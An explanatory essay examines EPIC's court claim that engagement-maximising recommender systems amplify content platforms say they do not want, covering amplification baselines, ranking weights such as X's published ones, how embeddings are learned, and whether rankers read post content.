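# Engagement as a Non-Expressive Goal: How Learned Ranking Rules Can Amplify Content That Platforms Say They Do Not Want

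## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Social media services such as Facebook, TikTok and YouTube show each user a feed, a running list of posts or videos that software called a recommender system picks and orders for that person. The companies also publish rules against certain content, such as hate speech or the encouragement of self-harm, and remove content that breaks them, but some of it still reaches people's feeds. In 2026, US courts began considering why this happens and whether it affects how far a government may regulate feeds.

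One answer came from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research centre that has worked on privacy and civil liberties since 1994. On 27 February 2026, EPIC and 18 scholars, most of them law professors, submitted the *Brief of Electronic Privacy Information Center and Law & Technology Scholars* to a federal court in San Jose, California. They wrote as amici curiae, outsiders who offer a court their view of a case, in support of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. TikTok, Meta and Google had sued Bonta to block parts of SB 976, a 2024 state law that requires companies to get a parent's consent before giving certain personalised feeds to users they know are minors.

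In the introduction to its brief, EPIC claims that the algorithms that personalise feeds "often amplify" messages that the companies say they do not want to publish "at all". It says this happens "in large part because" people give the machines "a non-expressive goal", to maximise use of the platform, and leave them to work out how to select and rank content. EPIC adds that nobody directs the machines to understand, or care, what messages they select. Judge Edward Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, quoted a neighbouring passage of the brief when he declined on 5 August to suspend the law. The case then went to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, where California filed its defence of the law in October, as MediaPost reported in *California To Court* (2026).

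The claim has four parts, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

- People set a goal, and the goal is maximum usage. This is a question of engineering. That people choose the objective is common ground, since the companies themselves pointed to that choice in court. What they choose is less clear. EPIC variously describes the goal as usage, time spent, engagement and behaviour that raises advertising revenue, while a YouTube vice president told the court that its system is "optimized for long-term user satisfaction".
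- The machine works out the selection rules. This too is engineering, and the answer is probably a matter of degree: how much of a feed's final order comes from patterns that software has found in data, and how much from numbers and filters that people wrote.
- The machine has no direction to understand messages. Engineers can check this as well, though the wording is loose. Software with no instruction to understand a post may still use a good deal of information about what is in it.
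- The result includes content that the operator says it does not want to publish. This is a question of measurement, and the amount matters. EPIC writes "often" in its introduction and "sometimes" thirteen pages later, where it cites a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* article about Facebook and vaccination.

The word "because" adds a causal claim to these. To show that the pursuit of usage put banned videos in a feed, one would need to know not only that they appeared but also what a feed with some other goal would have shown. "Non-expressive" is a legal conclusion, so inspecting the software cannot settle it. It is also a legal question whether a company still speaks through its feed when it lets software select the content and disowns some of what was selected.

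"Expressive" matters because the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how far American governments may regulate expression. A company that challenges a law as a speaker must first show that the law affects something expressive, meaning something that conveys the company's own message. The government has to justify the restriction only if the company succeeds. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated the enforcement of content rules as expressive but left open the status of algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes SB 976 on a different First Amendment ground. Mackey (2026), in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, bases the objection on the rights of the teenagers who would receive the recommended posts.

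### Feeds, engagement and content policies

SB 976 defines an "addictive feed" by the data it uses. The term covers a website or app, or part of one, that recommends, selects or prioritises users' posts for display based on information about the user or the user's device. There are exceptions, such as for material that the user expressly requested. The definition does not mention the goal of the ranking. A feed that used viewing history to raise users' satisfaction in surveys would fall under the law, but a list of the day's most popular videos that was the same for everyone would not. A feed could therefore fit EPIC's claim about a usage-maximising goal but not the statute that EPIC defends, or the reverse.

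*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) describes four stages in a recommender system. Moderation removes or flags items that break the operator's policies. Candidate generation cuts the remaining items, which may number in the millions, to about 500 that might interest the user. Ranking scores each of these by how engaging the system predicts it will be. Re-ranking then adjusts the list as a whole, for example to keep one creator from filling it. EPIC's claim is mostly about the ranking stage, though the content that reaches a user depends on all four.

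Engagement is recorded user behaviour, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent watching. Narayanan (2023) explains in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that operators use engagement as a proxy for aims they cannot measure post by post. A company may care about advertising revenue, or about whether people will still be happy with the service next year, but it has no good way to connect those aims to the choice of one post for one person at one moment. It does learn at once whether the person clicked.

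EPIC uses "engagement" slightly differently, to mean the probability that a user will interact with an item. This is predicted engagement, a model's estimate, which can differ greatly from what users actually do. According to Narayanan, users engage with under 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. Platforms also rarely rank feeds by predicted engagement alone. Brown repeats the observation that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement", since operators commonly lower the scores of clickbait or low-quality news.

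A content policy is the operator's published set of rules on what it removes or shows less often. Meta's Community Standards, for example, consist of 23 policies, each with a stated rationale. Content policies are the natural basis for testing the last part of EPIC's claim, because they record what the operator says it does not want.

### Amplification depends on the baseline

Amplification is harder to define. In its most useful sense, it means showing content more often than a stated alternative, the baseline, would. Changing the baseline can completely change the result.

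The same ranked feed can amplify a type of content relative to one baseline, reduce it relative to another, and leave it unchanged relative to a third. Suppose that 4 of every 100 posts in a user's ranked feed promote fake cures, while a chronological list of posts from the accounts this user follows would have contained 2 in every 100. The ranked feed has doubled the share, an amplification of 100%. Suppose also that 8 of every 100 posts uploaded to the platform that day promote fake cures. Relative to all uploads, the feed has halved the share. If last year's ranking software also showed 4 in 100, the current version has produced no amplification relative to that software.

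Published studies use different baselines. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) had an unusually good one, because Twitter had kept a randomly chosen control group, including nearly two million daily active accounts, on a reverse-chronological feed. Outside researchers have to find a substitute for such a group. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compared the algorithmic For You feed on X, as Twitter is now called, with the chronological Following feed. For You also includes posts from accounts that the user does not follow, so a difference between the feeds may reflect this wider pool of posts as much as the ranking.

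Other audits use baselines other than a chronological feed. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) used automated accounts, each with an interest such as gaming or food. It had two baselines: how often an account saw its topic early on, before the feed had adapted, and how often accounts with different interests saw that topic. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) compared what left-leaning and right-leaning test accounts saw on X with what politically balanced ones saw. A post that X promoted equally to everybody would score zero on that measure, even if X promoted it heavily.

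The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* defines algorithmic amplification as extra reach relative to "some other neutral baseline", but Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, argue that no candidate is obviously impartial. Their case against the usual choice, a chronological feed, seems strong. Such a feed rewards accounts that post often and has no defence against spam. It can also contain a higher proportion of "borderline" content, material close to breaking the rules, than a ranked feed does. A ranked feed could therefore compare well with a chronological one while still showing plenty of unwanted content. On YouTube the comparison hardly makes sense, since a chronological list of every new upload would be useless to viewers.

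Stray and colleagues also found people using "amplified" in two looser senses. In one, it means little more than "shown". In the other, it means that the user did not ask for the item or cannot tell why it appeared. Daphne Keller's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Amplification and Its Discontents*, comes close to the first sense. It counts any feature that raises exposure beyond basic hosting and transmission as amplification.

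EPIC names no baseline, and how much that matters depends on which argument the claim is meant to support. One of EPIC's legal arguments is that company staff lack control over which messages the software selects. That argument may require only that the software selects some banned content. The causal argument, that the pursuit of usage brings such content up, requires the claim to be true in the comparative sense.

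It also needs a way to separate the software's effect from its users'. A post may spread because the ranking favours it or because many people like that sort of post, and usually both are true. *Making Amplification Measurable* (2023), by the same three authors, proposes measuring how distribution changes between algorithms while users' behaviour stays constant. The paper acknowledges that this is difficult, because people adjust to a new algorithm, in some experiments over three to six months, and creators change what they post.

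### Prohibited, demoted and disliked content

Calling content "unwanted" also requires specifying who does not want it. Writers on feeds often conflate content that a policy prohibits, content that a policy allows but the operator demotes, and content that users say they dislike.

Prohibited content is the simplest case. TikTok bans hate speech and YouTube bans content that promotes voter suppression, so recommending such material goes against the operator's stated policy. Davila gives the example of content that encourages self-harm, writing that the companies' recommender systems "may nonetheless promote" it. He cites a page of the state's own brief as support, so the example illustrates the category but does not establish how often this happens.

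Demotion means ranking an item lower than it would otherwise stand, without removing it. Narayanan writes that Facebook demotes posts so that fewer people see and share them. Much of this material is borderline, meaning that the operator is willing to host it but would like it to reach fewer people. The term "unwanted content" covers both prohibited and demoted material, because the operator itself has expressed disapproval of both. But EPIC's phrase about messages that companies do not wish to publish "at all" fits only prohibited material. Evidence that a ranker promotes borderline posts would support the weaker claim that the software works against the operator's stated preferences about reach.

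What users dislike can differ from what a platform objects to. Many people may say they would rather not have seen a political post that insults the other side, even if it breaks no rule and is not demoted. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based timeline with a chronological one. The literature survey in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) lists among the findings on Twitter that its timeline amplifies divisive content that users say they do not want. That finding concerns the gap between what people click on and what they say they prefer, and does not establish whether Twitter objected to the content. Conversely, Narayanan points out that people who consume election misinformation may love it, even where the operator's policy forbids it.

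Which disliked content a platform demotes can change. According to Narayanan, Facebook surveyed users in early 2021 about which posts were good or bad for the world, trained models on the answers and used those models to demote the bad posts. Users' disapproval became Facebook's own only when Facebook chose to act on it.

EPIC's brief also cites evidence about what users want. A Massachusetts complaint alleges that TikTok weakened its tool for resetting a feed after engagement fell among people who used it, and a 2025 report found that Instagram's "not interested" button did not significantly change what the app recommended. Both are relevant to EPIC's argument that feeds override users' preferences, but neither is evidence that TikTok or Instagram recommended anything it had said it did not want to publish.

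## The goal people set: ranking scores and their weights

In most large recommender systems, the goal takes the form of a sum. For each post that might enter a user's feed, a model estimates the probability that this user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. People at the company choose which of these actions count and how heavily. The ranking score of a post is then

score = Σ w(k) × p(k)

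where p(k) is the predicted probability that the user takes action k, w(k) is the ranking weight of that action, and the sum covers every action the company has chosen to count. Posts with higher scores go nearer the top.

Suppose a system scores posts only on likes and comments. For one user, post A has a predicted like probability of 0.10 and a predicted comment probability of 0.01. For post B, the probabilities are 0.04 and 0.03. If both weights are 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A comes first. If the company raises the weight on comments to 15, A scores 0.10 + 15 × 0.01 = 0.25 and B scores 0.04 + 15 × 0.03 = 0.49, so B comes first. Whoever chose the weight of 15 presumably thought comments were worth more than likes, but did not need to judge either post.

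Facebook's engineers used to make choices somewhat closer to the content. In 2010 the company ranked posts with EdgeRank, a formula that Narayanan describes as entirely hand-written. Engineers gave each type of item a weight, such as a higher weight for photos than for text. They also wrote the rule that estimated how much a user wanted to hear from a given poster. In the design that replaced EdgeRank, people set weights for types of behaviour, and the software learns from data whether a particular user responds more to photos or to text.

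### What the companies have disclosed

Meta, YouTube and TikTok all gave the California court sworn declarations about their systems. In one of its declarations, Meta lists p(like), p(comment) and p(video completion) among its prediction models, and describes them as similar to those used "across the industry". Davila cites all three companies for the next step, in which the system combines such predictions into a single ranking score. EPIC quotes a second Meta declaration, by Backstrom, which lists less familiar predictions, including the likelihood that a user will "meaningfully interact" with a post, that the interaction will encourage others to share more, that the user will click on the author's profile, and that the user will find the post worth their time.

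The declarations describe the overall aim in warmer terms. Goodrow, YouTube's vice president of engineering, wrote that the system tries to predict what will be "relevant, enjoyable, and valuable" to a user. Zhou, for TikTok, wrote of finding the videos that would be "most interesting and informative to that person". These statements are sworn, but the companies submitted them to show that their feeds convey a message, so they had a reason to prefer "valuable" to "time spent". Davila summarises the companies' own argument more bluntly, saying that the objective people chose was to maximise user engagement. He does not reconcile this with Goodrow's "long-term user satisfaction". The passages that he and EPIC quote do not give the weights, so we cannot tell from them how much each prediction counts.

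Twitter published weights in 2023. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from a New York University research centre, reproduces a reading of them that Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, posted on 31 March that year. He read a like as worth half a retweet, a reply as worth 27 retweets, and a reply that drew a response from the tweet's author as worth 75. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives a newer list, with 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the author engages with. Twitter therefore appears to have halved the weight on replies soon after publishing it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* mentions one such early update to the weights file and adds that platforms tend to change their weights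 frequently.

According to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an analysis of the 2023 code, each weight was a setting that staff could change without deploying new code. They could set the weight for replies that the author engages with to any value from −10,000 to 10,000, so the same prediction could have moved a post far up or far down the feed.

X's owner, Elon Musk, had promised to keep the published code current, but in January 2026 Social Media Today complained that this had not happened. X released a new system that month and promised an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. On 15 May, X (2026) added a version that outsiders could run, but Glitchwire's *X Open Sources Its Algorithm Again* pointed out that X was still withholding the exact weights. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X released its working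 weights on 13 August. The August code also covers the filters for problematic content, according to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*.

### Reading X's weights

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, finds that X's model makes about sixty predictions for each post and that the system multiplies each by a weight. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20 and reporting the post −234. The model predicts how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post, and each predicted second adds 0.004 to the score.

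The formula multiplies each weight by the probability that this particular viewer will take the action, not by the number of likes or reports a post has already received. The title of Antipov's article puts copying a link at 40 times the value of a like, which is correct as a ratio of weights. Other readers divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. People report posts far less often than they like them. If the model gives a viewer a 0.1% chance of reporting a post, the post loses 0.234 points, about what a 47% chance of a like would add. According to a comment in X's code, rare actions need large weights because their predictions would otherwise not affect the order at all.

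The weights reflect both how much X values an action and how rare that action is. An outsider who has only the weights cannot separate the two. A weight of 20 on copying links might mean that X values link-copying highly, or mostly that few people do it.

X's staff also wrote rules that apply after the sum:

- If the negative predictions outweigh the positive ones, the system squeezes the score into a narrow band just above zero, below every other post.
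- An author's second post in a feed keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%, with a floor of 25% for later ones.
- Posts from accounts that the user does not follow keep 75%, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow.
- One post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can move up to around the fifteenth place, to give it a chance of being seen.

When two users follow each other, X also raises the weight on replies to each other's original posts from 5 to 20. A 2% chance of a reply then adds 0.40 points to a post's score instead of 0.10. The change helps friends' posts that the viewer is likely to reply to much more than those the viewer would probably read without replying.

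None of these rules came from the training data. But they do not prove that X has aims other than usage, since a varied feed with more friends in it may well keep people on the app longer.

### How much of the score is usage?

How well EPIC's description fits X's formula depends on what "usage" means. If it means anything people do on the platform, the description fits quite well, because the formula's positive terms are predictions of clicks, replies, shares, viewing and similar behaviour. The fit is looser if "usage" means time spent, as it does elsewhere in EPIC's brief. Thirty seconds of predicted viewing adds 0.12 points to a post's score on X, as much as a 2.4% chance of a reply. Calculating how much of a typical score comes from time would require the average predictions as well as the weights.

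A ranking score can also include negative terms, which subtract points for reactions such as a report or a tap on "not interested". These reactions are recorded behaviour too, but a score that subtracts points for them is built to reduce some reactions as well as increase others. Twitter's 2023 formula put a high weight on predicted negative feedback, which the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed because it let users improve their feeds by indicating what they did not want. The motive could still be commercial, since people who keep seeing posts they want to report may leave.

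Survey answers differ more clearly from usage data. Meta's *Ranking and Content* explains that the company asks people whether a post was "worth your time" and uses the answers to predict which other posts they will find worthwhile. This is presumably the source of the worth-their-time prediction in Backstrom's list. EPIC quotes that list as evidence that computers decide how personal data shapes a feed, but at least one item on it predicts an opinion. An older example from outside social media is Netflix, which first set out to recommend films that a customer would rate highly on a scale of one to five, though it has since moved to something more complex.

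A survey term's influence on the ranking depends on its weight. Suppose comments are still weighted at 15 and the model predicts a 60% chance that the user would call post A worth their time and a 30% chance for post B. If the company gives this prediction a weight of 1, A scores 0.25 + 0.60 = 0.85 and B scores 0.49 + 0.30 = 0.79, so A returns to the top. At a weight of 0.5, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.64, so B stays ahead. A leads only when the weight is above 0.8. With a weight of either 1 or 0.5, Meta could truthfully tell a court that it ranks posts partly by whether people find them worthwhile.

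Surveys also produce much less data than behaviour does. In a 2016 paper that Narayanan quotes, YouTube researchers said they had thumbs-up ratings and surveys but trained their model on which videos people finished, because they had orders of magnitude more data on viewing. EPIC similarly calls behavioural data, as opposed to explicit feedback, the "primary fuel" of these systems, which is a more modest claim than "maximize usage" and has better evidence behind it.

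YouTube has changed its goal at least twice, if one takes Goodrow's declaration at face value. Before 2012 it favoured the videos that people were most likely to click on, and clickbait thumbnails, some of them sexualised, spread across the site. It then switched to expected watch time, so a video that someone abandons after a minute gets credit for only that minute. Narayanan still listed watch time as YouTube's main target in 2023, whereas Goodrow now names long-term satisfaction.

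The 2012 change replaced one measure of usage with another that was better for viewers. A change to satisfaction could change the goal more, depending on how YouTube measures it. The goal would be different if the company asked viewers how satisfied they were and gave their answers real weight, but it may be close to the old one if YouTube infers satisfaction mainly from how much people watch and whether they return.

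### Choosing between versions

Companies usually run an A/B test before adopting a new weight or model for everyone. They give the new version to a randomly selected group of users, keep a control group on the old version, and compare the two. Because the groups differ only by chance and by the version they received, a large enough difference can be attributed to the change. In the simple case Narayanan describes, the company compares how many people in each group open the app on a given day.

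Usage can therefore affect the goal in a second way, through the choice of weights. Suppose the company in the earlier example tries weights of 5, 10 and 15 on comments and keeps whichever brings the most people back each day. Its ranking score would still include only likes and comments, but the company would have chosen the comment weight to maximise visits. Even a complete list of published weights would not show whether this had happened.

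Facebook's demotion of posts that users considered "bad for the world" shows how such a test can determine how far a company pursues another goal. The first model suppressed objectionable content, but people opened the app less often. According to Narayanan, Facebook then deployed a weaker version. If that version still reduced visits, the company gave up a little usage for a different goal. If it didn't, Facebook pursued the other goal only as far as it could without losing usage. His account is compatible with both possibilities, and neither is quite the same as maximising usage, which gives no reason to demote such posts unless doing so brings people back.

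Companies also report measures other than usage. On the blog of TensorFlow (2019), a software library for machine learning, Twitter defined a relevant tweet partly by how likely the user was to engage with it and partly by how likely it was to encourage "healthy public conversation". To show that ranking worked, Twitter cited surveys in which users were more satisfied, along with evidence that they had more conversations and were more likely to come back. When these measures conflict, a company has to choose which one to follow.

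Companies make so many changes that they can seldom keep a test running for six months, so they mostly learn about effects that appear quickly. Facebook did run a long test on notifications, and found that sending more of them increased engagement in the short term but reduced it over a year. A team that had stopped the test early would have adopted a change that reduced usage in the long run. Some effects would not show up even in a long test. If people leave because they have read that a platform harms democracy, they may leave the test group and the control group in equal numbers.

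The public record is vague about who makes these decisions. Davila refers to "human employees" who develop and monitor the systems. In Narayanan's account of Facebook, people set the weights by hand, but he also describes contextual bandits, algorithms that automate some of the testing and adjust the system according to the results. Where a company uses them, its staff may choose the measure of success and leave some of the adjustments to software.

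### "Maximize usage" as a summary

EPIC is right to give usage a large place in the goal, but its word "maximize" is harder to defend. Facebook's 2018 "meaningful social interactions" formula, for example, gave extra credit to posts from friends and family. Narayanan points out that a system designed purely for engagement would not need this, since it could learn from behaviour how much each user likes friends' posts. He reads the extra credit as an attempt to resist short-term engagement in the hope of greater later satisfaction, which the algorithm could not measure.

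EPIC can reasonably reply that a company is still pursuing usage, only over a longer period, if it wants satisfied users because they come back. On that view, YouTube's satisfaction goal and Facebook's preference for friends are better ways of maximising usage. The reply is plausible as an account of motive, but it makes EPIC's claim very hard to disprove, since almost anything that improves a feed could count as a way to increase long-term usage. It also changes what the claim predicts, because a feed tuned for this week's viewing time could show quite different posts from one tuned for whether people are still happy next year, even if the company wants the same revenue from both.

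One can tell the two apart by checking how often the company adopted changes that improved users' survey answers but reduced their visits. The "bad for the world" model is one partial example from one company. For YouTube and TikTok, the declarations quoted in the California case state the aims but not the weights or test results that would show which aim takes priority.

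## How the machine works out the rules, and what it knows of meaning

People choose the ranking weights, but those weights multiply predictions made by models, and nobody writes down how a model should arrive at its predictions. EPIC is describing these models when it writes that "the computer, and not humans" determines how personal data will influence a feed. Its brief says not only that nobody directs the software to understand messages, but also that the algorithms are "blind to the meaning of the media selected". Whether that is true depends on what information the models receive about each post, which differs between platforms and has changed at X since 2023.

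### From millions of posts to 35

Readers can follow a single request from start to finish in X's published code. The figures in this table come from X's January 2026 documentation and from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which examines the August code.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The user's history and millions of posts | A few thousand candidates |
| Prediction | The user's history and the candidates | About sixty predictions for each candidate |
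| Scoring | The predictions and the ranking weights | One score for each candidate |
| Final ordering | The scored candidates | 50 selected posts, of which the user gets 35 |

Retrieval has to be fast, so it is rough. X draws candidates from two main sources. One, called Thunder, keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. The other, Phoenix retrieval, searches posts from everyone else for those that best match the user's past behaviour. A post that neither source returns cannot appear in the feed, however high its score would have been. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, and posts that come from blocked accounts or contain words the user has muted.

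The 2023 system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from followed accounts, and used a small model to thin them out before the main ranker scored the rest, as *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* describes. The 2026 code sends the retrieved posts straight to the main model.

That model can relate a candidate post to the user's history but not to the other candidates, so a post gets the same predictions whatever else is in the batch. This lets X store scored candidates and reuse them if the user refreshes the feed within three minutes.

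After the weighted sum and the adjustments for authors and strangers, another step balances score against variety among roughly the top 150 posts, so that near-duplicates do not fill the screen. X needs only 35 posts but selects 50, because its visibility checks for spam, violence and gore, among other things, run after the ranking and may remove some.

### Learning from who watched what

Retrieval and prediction both depend on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a user or an item, and training adjusts the numbers so that a user's list lines up with those of the items the user tends to respond to. Even the small demonstration model that X released in May uses 256 numbers per list, but two are enough to show the method.

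Suppose a user has the embedding (0.9, 0.2), video A has (1.0, 0.1) and video B has (0.2, 1.0). To measure how well a video matches the user, the software multiplies their first numbers together, multiplies their second numbers together, and adds the two products. This sum is called the dot product.

- For video A: 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.92
- For video B: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.38

Video A is the better match. All six numbers came from records of who watched what, and the software has not processed the videos' pictures or sound. If A turned out to be about cooking and B about football, a person might conclude that the first number stands for an interest in cooking, though nobody assigned it that meaning.

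They typically start out random. Training then improves them one logged event at a time:

1. The platform records an impression, meaning that it showed video B to this user, along with what the user did next.
2. The record becomes a labelled example. If the model is learning to predict whether people finish videos, the label is 1 if the user finished B and 0 otherwise.
3. The model makes its prediction from the current numbers. A common method converts the dot product s into a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). For s = 0.38, this gives p = 0.59.
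4. The training software compares the prediction with the label. Suppose the user finished the video. The usual measure of error, or loss, is then −ln(p), which is 0.52 here. Had the model predicted only a 5% chance, the loss would have been 3.0. If the user had not finished, the loss would have been −ln(1 − p).
5. The software adjusts the numbers to reduce the loss. For this measure, each list moves by a small step size × (label − prediction) × the other list. With a step size of 0.1, the user's embedding becomes about (0.91, 0.24) and the video's about (0.24, 1.01).

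The dot product is now 0.46 instead of 0.38, so the model would predict a 61% chance of finishing B. Real predictions are usually much lower because people engage with few of the posts they see, but the same procedure is repeated over billions of examples.

Now suppose that many people who finish B also finish a third video, C. Training pulls both videos towards the same users, so B and C end up near each other. C then becomes a good match for our user, who has never seen it. That people who finish B will like C is a learned rule. No engineer wrote it, and it exists only in the numbers that give the positions of users and videos.

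The example also shows why a platform's ability to group videos by subject is weak evidence that its software processes the subject. EPIC quotes Goodrow as saying that YouTube's system could find a user more videos "on similar subject matters", such as self-driving cars, that people with similar interests enjoyed. Software could do this by analysing the videos, or by using only records showing that people who watch one such video tend to watch others.

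Instagram uses a more flexible version of the method to find candidates for its Explore page. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes a two-tower model, in which one neural network turns information about a user into an embedding and a second does the same for an item. During training, the networks learn to produce embeddings whose similarity predicts events such as a like.

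X's main ranker is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, but it processes a sequence of the user's past actions instead of a sequence of words. Mintlify's *Hash based embeddings* traces one action through the code, a like on the home timeline, which is represented by the post's ID number, its author's ID number, the type of action and the place where it happened. Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, an engineer's account of the May code, explains that a formula converts each ID into several positions in a large table of embeddings, and the software adds up the embeddings at those positions. A new post's ID has not yet appeared in training, so the prediction presumably depends mostly on the post's author.

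### How much people still decide

EPIC is therefore right that software finds the patterns, but the patterns come from the logged behaviour of users, which the phrase "the machine decides the rules" leaves out. The Knight First Amendment Institute holds that data matters much more than code here, because two different algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data.

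Before training begins, engineers also choose which actions the model should predict, which records it learns from, and what information it receives about each user and post. After training, they combine the predictions using weights. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* treats the predictions as forecasts and the weights as the platform's judgment of how much each forecast should count.

X describes its system as more reliant on machine learning than its code shows it to be. The company says it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature", meaning inputs that engineers design to indicate what matters, and most heuristics, or hand-written rules of thumb. But Bessi found 22 actions with engineer-tuned weights in the May release. The same code estimates how much the accounts a viewer follows overlap with those a post's author follows. An engineer evidently chose to supply this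 estimate to the model, and Bessi calls it "feature engineering in disguise".

An outsider also cannot recover the learned rules from what X has published. The released model is a small demonstration version. In *Excluded to reduce gameability*, onyxdigital points out that the reason a given post ranked where it did lies in the parameters of the much larger production model, so the code shows the architecture but not the resulting rankings.

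### Three kinds of ranker

The easiest way to test the claim that the software does not understand messages is to look at what information each ranker receives about a post. A content-blind ranker receives only records of behaviour, as in the example with videos A and B. A content-aware ranker also receives information about the post itself, such as its caption, audio, images or a topic label. A third kind is built on a large language model, which has been trained on a great deal of text and may be able to tell a post that promotes a fake cure from one that mocks it.

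Instagram's retrieval model can use a post's content. Meta says the model accepts arbitrary features of the user, the media and the author, and presents this as an advance on its earlier method, Word2Vec, which apparently used only behaviour. Twitter's 2023 ranker also used content. CSMaP lists the tweet's text among the thousands of signals the ranker used to predict likes and replies.

*Improving Recommendation Systems & Search in the Age of LLMs*, Yan's survey of industrial systems, reports that recommenders increasingly adopt language models and multimodal content, which combines text with material such as images or sound. A ranker described as "built on a language model" may take the post itself as input, or it may use only the language model's architecture and take ID numbers instead. The second kind of ranker has no more access to the wording of a post than the toy example had.

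The line between content-blind and content-aware rankers is also blurry. X's ranker is not strictly content-blind, because it receives the author's ID, which is a fact about the post and not a record of anyone's behaviour. If an account posts only about vaccines, its embedding will come to represent something close to that subject, and perhaps the account's position on it.

### What Grok does at X

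X has described its ranker in ways that suggest the first kind of language model, but has published code for the second. IBTimes UK's *Is Elon Musk About to Let AI Run X?* reports that on 17 October 2025 Musk announced that Grok, his company xAI's language model, "will literally read every post and watch every video" to match users with content. That would be more than 100 million items a day.

Three months later, the documentation for the released ranker described a different design. X (2026) took the transformer from Grok-1, an earlier open release, and adapted it to new inputs: scrambled ID numbers for users, posts and authors, the user's past actions, and the part of the app where they occurred. The inputs do not include the text of posts, so "Grok-based" describes the network's architecture. Bessi reached the same conclusion about the May code, in which the ranker receives engagement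 sequences and ID embeddings but nothing that indicates a post's subject.

Twitter's older ranker took a tweet's text as an input, but the published version of its AI successor does not. X says the January code is representative of its internal model apart from changes for scale. However, Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* reports that Grok's role in prioritising posts is unclear, and X has revised its code many times since. The evidence that the ranker does not use text is good for the first half of 2026 and weaker for the model running in December.

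X does analyse content, but in a separate service called Grox. It processes the text and images of posts and transcribes speech in videos so that classifiers can use it. According to Bessi, its jobs include detecting spam, assigning posts to categories, applying X's rules and picking out potential "bangers", or hits. For this last job, Grok supplies a list of current topics. *x-algo*, another analysis of the May release, likewise lists a Grok "content-judging pipeline" separately from the scoring formula.

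The results of this analysis affect the feed in several places. Visibility filters use safety labels to remove posts. X also uses the labels when placing advertisements. It avoids putting one directly above or below a post that its software rates as medium risk, and one of the two methods in the code rearranges ordinary posts to make that possible. A harmless post that quotes a risky one takes on the risky post's rating. Here X has directed machines to assess what posts contain, but for the benefit of advertisers.

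Grok's labels may now affect the ranking score. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* describes a release from around the start of December 2026 in which Grok's spam check labels posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description of the label for replies, predicted replies "are not counted" when the system ranks the post. Suppose the model predicts a 5% chance that a user will reply to a mutual follower's post. Replies between mutual followers have a weight of 20, so this prediction would normally add 1 point to the score, but it would add nothing if the post had the label. For comparison, a like predicted with 100% certainty adds 0.708 points in that release.

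Mick could not confirm that the feature was live, because the final switch is not in the public code. If the feature is live, X's feed combines a model that predicts replies without using the text and another that uses the text to decide whether the prediction counts. This differs from EPIC's account, in which behavioural profiling and content moderation are "entirely separate processes".

### The dispute over TikTok

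The argument that TikTok's ranker is content-blind comes mainly from the company's opponents. The attorney general of Illinois alleges that the recommender uses only interaction history, not features of the videos. *TikTok After Moody*, a note by Zhao, a Harvard law student, on the state cases against the company, compares such a system to astronomy's treatment of dark matter, because it infers the videos from their effect on users without observing them directly. Interaction history would include a video's likes and shares and the viewing records of the people who watched it. It would exclude length, resolution and subject matter, which could be determined even if nobody had watched the video.

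In a June 2020 public explanation of the For You feed, TikTok said its recommendations take into account information about the video, such as captions, sounds and hashtags, as well as user interactions and device settings. It said signals of strong interest, such as finishing a long video, had the most influence. If that description still holds, the allegation that recommendations rely only on interaction history is wrong, at least for the system as a whole.

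EPIC quotes a TikTok employee who said that the algorithm "doesn't qualitatively understand" the content. EPIC seems to have taken the quotation from Massachusetts's complaint against TikTok, so it was selected by the company's opponent in a lawsuit. The quotation is consistent with TikTok's 2020 list, because a hashtag or a song can enter a model as an ID number, just as an author does at X. The model could then learn that people who finish videos with song 4471 tend to finish other videos with that song, without any analysis of the lyrics.

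Such a model would fail Zhao's test for a ranker without expression, which is whether the system makes decisions based on features of the videos. It also would not understand the videos in any ordinary sense. The employee's remark could be true even if the Illinois allegation is false, though people often read the two as the same claim.

No court has decided which account of the inputs is right. Illinois defeated TikTok's motion to dismiss, but at that stage the judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, and Zhao's argument is expressly about "the complaint's facts". Zhao also notes that TikTok has not publicly described its algorithm in detail. A list of the production ranker's inputs, with separate entries for retrieval and ranking, would answer most of the question.

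### A model can represent meaning and still predict only behaviour

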